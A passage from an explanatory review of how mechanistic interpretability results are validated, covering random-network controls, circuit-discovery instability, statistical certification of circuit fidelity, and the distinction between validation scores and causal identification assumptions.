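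One control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this for sparse dictionaries in 2025, using another language model to rate how interpretable the latents were. Latents from random transformers received ratings similar to those from trained ones. A possible reason is that even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a dictionary can learn a latent that is active only for "cat". A good rating may then reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that a trained model's latents are meaningful, though the latents may still be so. Earlier work with swaps had similar results, since DAS found an effective direction in a random MLP and flexible alignment maps fitted random networks.

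A different control is to intervene on random directions or components in the trained network, which shows whether the chosen unit matters more than others of the same size. Jing and colleagues needed this comparison to see that removing their past-tense latents had hardly more effect than removing random ones.

Researchers should also test a unit on pairs they did not use to find it. The private test set of *MIB* contains names and objects absent from its public data, which penalises methods that memorise particular words. Passing such a test does not prove that the unit was identified correctly, as the misleading direction in GPT-2 showed.

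Finally, researchers can rerun the search to see whether it finds the same circuit. When Geng and colleagues ran each of their four methods 30 times on the John and Mary task, every method returned 30 different circuits. Each circuit had 963 edges and two could differ by only one, so the number of different circuits does not show how much they disagreed. In a 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and found that the circuits from EAP-IG varied considerably when they resampled or paraphrased the prompts or changed the method's settings.

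Circuits can vary between runs and still be good. The 30 EAP-IG circuits for the John and Mary task agreed with the model 98% of the time on average, close to the published circuit's 99%. But a researcher who had run the search only once would have had no reason to prefer the circuit it found to the other 29.

### How many tests are enough

Any score from a sample of prompts is an estimate, and researchers often report it without saying how uncertain it is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to attach guarantees to it. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. The quantity to estimate is then

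θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is a random input, I is a random intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1.

If a researcher runs n independent tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Estimating interchange-intervention accuracy to within 0.05 then takes 738 tests, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445.

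This guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses n in advance. In practice, researchers look at the results as they come in and may stop when they like what they see, which makes them more likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks the results.

One type of confidence set is built from bets. For each possible average score m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and makes a series of bets that the true average is not m. If the true average is m, the gambler has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The 95% confidence set therefore contains every m for which the gambler has not reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, this method needs far fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality.

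Asiaee tested circuits for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small by copying their clean activations into corrupted runs. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to certify that the true figure was at least 90%, while the other type of sequence needed 1,875. A circuit of only three name movers recovered 96.4%, and certifying the same threshold took 110 tests.

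The second result shows that a certified circuit can be incomplete. The certificate guarantees high recovery, but the circuit includes only the name movers, which are the last stage of the computation.

A fidelity score also depends on the interventions used to measure it, and means little unless they are reported. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and compared this simplified network with the original under matching swaps. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

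Researchers who test many candidates and report the best one also need to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method is to divide the allowed false-positive rate by the number of candidates. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an overall rate of 0.05 leaves about 0.00035 for each head.

### Validation and causal claims

Asiaee says that these guarantees solve a problem of estimation, not identification. Lin and Liu (2026) make this distinction their main argument in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They use "identification" as economists do, to mean the assumptions that let us draw a causal conclusion from data. For example, to estimate a training course's effect on wages by comparing people who did and did not take it, we have to assume that the two groups were otherwise alike. A larger sample makes the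 comparison more precise but does not make the assumption true.

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers often report a validation score in place of such assumptions.

| Method | What researchers usually report | Assumption that the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The effect does not pass through dormant or parallel pathways |
| Steering with latents | Change in behaviour | The dictionary is the network's own, and its latents do not split further |
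| DAS | Interchange-intervention accuracy | The search found a real alignment rather than a spurious one |
| Probing and removal | Effect of the removal | The information is in one place, and the removal is complete |

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions; the other four stated none. They judged that five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so partly, and two kept them separate.

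The audit is a weak basis for claims about the whole field because its ten papers were chosen deliberately rather than sampled, and one person did all the coding. The paper acknowledges both limits. It also says that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although their circuit has 26.

In a larger audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract cannot show whether a paper has such a section, so this result is weak evidence of what the papers contain. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved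 the disagreements.

Their argument does not depend on these counts. A high score did not show that the proposed mechanism was right in any of these cases: the misleading direction in GPT-2, the algorithms that fit untrained networks, and the InterpBench circuits that outperform the known one.

Validation and identification differ less sharply than Lin and Liu suggest, because some validation tests do examine an assumption. One assumption they list for activation patching is that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with joint removals and found a large gap.

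Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the John and Mary circuit, authors would have to list the assumptions that patching activates no dormant pathway and that the logit difference captures the behaviour they want to explain. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become a formality, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that an experiment could show to be false.
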